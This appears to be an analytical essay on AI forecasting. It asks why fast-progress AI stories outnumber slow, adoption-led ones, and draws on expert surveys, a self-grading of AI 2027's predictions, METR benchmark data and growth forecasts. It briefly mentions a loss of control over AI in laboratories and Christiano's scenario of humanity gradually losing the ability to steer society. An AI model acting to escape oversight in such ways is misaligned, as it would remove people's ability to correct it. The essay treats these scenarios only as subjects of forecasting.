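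The general public does not consistently predict faster progress than experts do, although it might be expected to if well-known stories shape what it thinks. In *Introducing LEAP*, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of the comparisons. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, however, it gave the rapid scenario a slightly higher probability than the economists did, so fast stories may have had some influence.

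### Surveys have selection effects too

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and their final sample contained 121, or about 2.5%. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger, less often cited and more often European than the economists on the contact list as a whole. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

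Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the results, but weighting cannot correct for interest in AI. An economist who thinks AI is a fad may not want to spend a working day on it, and an engineer who expects superintelligence next year may be too busy. It is unclear which group's absence affects the results more.

AI Impacts had worried that optimists choose to work on AI, but newer evidence is reassuring. The panel's computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy experts give similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Profession therefore explains little of what the panelists expect, although they all agreed to answer questions about AI every month and so may not be typical of their professions.

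The wording of a survey question can affect the answers more than the choice of respondents does. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median date for AI that outperforms people at all tasks was 2047. Other respondents were asked about AI that could fully automate all occupations, and their median was 69 years later. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because an AI that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining them and showing how widely individual researchers differ, instead of quoting a single date. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its *FAQ* said the results would be released soon.

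*A major flaw* also objects that even the panel's slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. With no scenario for stagnation, respondents may have taken "slow" as a baseline and overestimated progress. One of the panel's researchers replied that the slow scenario also covers anything slower, and that some people thought it had already come true. The researcher added that the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities, because the middle of the range deserved more study. Storytellers often focus on the extremes instead, which explains some of the difference between surveys and stories.

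### Perhaps fast stories are common because they are right

Informed people might write fast stories because the evidence suggests that progress will be fast. *AI 2027* is a good test, since it contained dated predictions and became famous before anyone knew how they would turn out. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measures the group could quantify had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

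| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By the middle of the year, the best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| The leader is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0–2 months |
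| AI assistants struggle to find wide use | They did |

The 65% depends on how the group combined its results. Averaging the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. At 65% of the planned speed, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Later in 2026 it estimated the pace of events at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, with 75% as its central figure.

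This is a good record for a scenario that its authors called faster than their median forecasts, and it counts against the view that AI would stall in 2025. However, the authors graded themselves, and so far they have mostly tested the early part of the scenario. In the first grading, events were behind schedule on the measure that matters most for the rest of the scenario, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. This was mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. One of the authors made the same point in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, adding that revenue had since moved further ahead of the predictions.

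Evidence on the speed-up is mixed. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Staff at Anthropic later estimated that AI doubled their coding speed, and by April 2026 their average estimate had risen to about fourfold. These estimates are opinions, and coding is only part of AI research, but the rise is what we would expect if a pace-driven story were true.

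The scenario's social predictions have done less well. In the later grading, the group's biggest error was about how important the public considers AI, and the Chinese government had not brought the country's AI projects together as the story describes. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had a similar weakness. Astral Codex Ten mentions a wave of AI propaganda that he predicted but that never came, and two events that came earlier than he predicted. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025.

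The 2021 forecast is weaker evidence than *AI 2027*, because most people heard of it after it had proved accurate. If 20 people each publish a forecast with an independent 5% chance of looking prophetic, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Judging fast forecasts fairly requires including those that failed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of scored forecasts, includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it marks as mostly false. Another forecaster defined AGI as proving theorems as well as he could, and offered to bet up to $100,000 that a particular system would reach it by the end of that year, which it did not.

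Forecasters who expect slower progress have made mistakes too. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted scores on a test of hard programming problems, and its median expert expected the best AI to reach 14% in 2026. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI systems outpaced most of these near-term forecasts.

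Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when panellists forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI completes with 80% success. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

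Other forecasters, the participants in a public survey, expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, though, by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of overestimates like the one on SWE-bench. It also explains why a benchmark cannot settle when AGI will arrive. Lifland and the founders of Mechanize differ greatly on the date, largely because they disagree about what high scores mean.

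The record gives some support to the rival explanation. Progress has been slower than in the best-known fast scenario but faster than the institute's typical expert predicted, so the experts' later dates may partly reflect caution. If so, some of the excess of fast stories comes from writers responding to evidence rather than from selection.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than these test results have improved. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). This share doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. Heavy spending by a small number of firms could explain why revenue has grown so much faster.

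### Rapid progress would not decide which kind of story is right

If the rapid scenario comes true in 2030, a pace-driven story will have described the technology correctly, but the main events might still depend on adoption. Karger and colleagues asked economists to predict growth in that scenario. The median forecast was 3.3% a year around 2030 and 3.5% around 2050. The US economy grew faster than that between 1951 and 1973.

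Many people who expect rapid progress would find this forecast bizarre. If AI can finish years of research in days, they would expect a great many inventions and a far larger boom. The AI experts predicted more growth than the economists, but still only 5.3% a year around 2050. The economists were also very unsure. They gave a 10% chance that growth in 2050 would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. Some said that social unrest or threats to human survival, the kind of events that fast stories describe, could slow growth.

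Karger and colleagues separated the variation in long-run forecasts into two sources and found that respondents disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. A year of surprising test scores could therefore bring people closer together on the speed of AI progress without resolving most of their disagreement.

Low economic growth would not prove a diffusion-led story right either, because a secret military advantage like the one governments fear in *AI 2027* would barely show up in national accounts. It matters more whether AI that automates AI research compresses years of progress into months. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports that some people expect such a speed-up to transform the economy, while others doubt it would have dramatic effects. If it happened while ordinary firms carried on much as before,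 both stories would be partly right, the pace-driven one about AI laboratories and the diffusion-led one about those firms. Which story was the main one would depend on whether events in the laboratories, such as a loss of control over AI, affected everyone else.

### Giving unlikely futures more attention

People who think a fast future is unlikely may still have good reason to write about it most. A planner might give each future attention in proportion to its probability multiplied by what is at stake. If the fast future has a 14% chance and the slow one 86%, but ten times as much is at stake in the fast one, the weights are 0.14 × 10 = 1.4 and 0.86 × 1 = 0.86. The fast future would then get about 62% of the attention.

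If every author followed this rule, 62% of stories would be fast even though everyone thought a fast future had only a 14% chance. If we enter these probabilities into the formula as shares of people, the selection ratio is exactly 10, the same as the ratio of the stakes. This would happen without any author exaggerating or any reader preferring excitement to truth. A high selection ratio is therefore not evidence of bias, but it does mean that readers who treat the share of fast stories as the probability of a fast future will be badly misled.

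Lifland gave AXRP a related reason for writing an improbable story. He said a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but working through a specific one in detail is valuable even if it is unlikely. Someone looking for weak points in a government's emergency plans learns more from a detailed account of a crisis than from a list of probabilities.

The argument from stakes justifies attention to fast futures, but the twentieth story about a race between two AI companies will probably teach planners less than the first good one about a health system that comes to depend on AI it cannot check. The argument also assumes that the slow future is milder, but in the gradual failure Christiano describes, people permanently lose their ability to steer society, so the stakes could be just as high. If both futures were equally serious, the planner in the example would give the fast one only 14% of the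 attention.

A fast future leaves little time to react, which is a reason to prepare for it early even if a slow future is more likely. But a society can't quickly retrain its doctors or rewrite its insurance law, so some preparations for slow futures also have to start decades ahead.

### How researchers could measure the selection ratio

An expectation has to pass through several steps before it becomes a famous story, and researchers could measure each step separately. The last steps, in which readers finish, share and remember some stories but not others, are the easiest to study. Several writers could each write a fast and a slow story of the same length, with similar characters and equally good or bad endings. Researchers would give each randomly chosen reader one story, record whether the reader finished and shared it, and test a month later what the reader remembered.

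If 5% of readers shared the slow stories and 7.5% shared the fast ones, that step would contribute a ratio of 1.5. The researchers would need about 1,500 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference with a standard test. They would also need many pairs of stories, because with a single pair the difference could come from something other than speed, such as a more likeable character.

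However, if slow futures are harder to write about, an experiment that uses only equally well-written stories removes the disadvantage it is meant to find. Researchers could measure that disadvantage by giving writers the same number of hours for each version and asking editors who don't know the study's purpose to rate the drafts. A second group of readers would then read all the drafts unedited, whatever their quality.

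For the earlier steps, researchers could survey forecasters about what they expect and what they have written. In an invented example, 100 forecasters expect a pace-driven future and 20 of them have drafted a story or essay about it, while 200 expect a diffusion-led future and 10 have done so. The rates are 20% and 5%, so forecasters who expect a pace-driven future are four times as likely to have written about it. Researchers should also ask which future each person considers most important, to see how much of the difference comes from a deliberate focus on high stakes.

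The institute's panel would be a convenient place to start. Its members had written 1.7 million words of explanation by the end of the third survey, and many of these passages show whether the writer expects events to depend on AI's capabilities or on its adoption. Researchers could compare these explanations with what the same people have published. Karger and colleagues have already used language models to label the reasons in their respondents' answers, so sorting the explanations need not take long.

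Unpublished drafts are the hardest evidence to study. Magazines, think tanks and writing contests could report how many pieces they received and accepted about rapid AI progress, and how many about AI's spread through society. Contest organisers would have to leave the date of AGI open, which the Future of Life Institute didn't do in its worldbuilding competition. Writers could also submit abandoned drafts anonymously, although those who kept their drafts may not be typical.

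Multiplying the results would estimate the whole ratio. If pace-driven expectations were twice as likely to reach a draft, those drafts were 1.5 times as likely to be published, and the published stories were 1.3 times as likely to become widely read, the ratio would be 3.9. An 80% share of pace-driven stories would then mean that informed people were about evenly divided.
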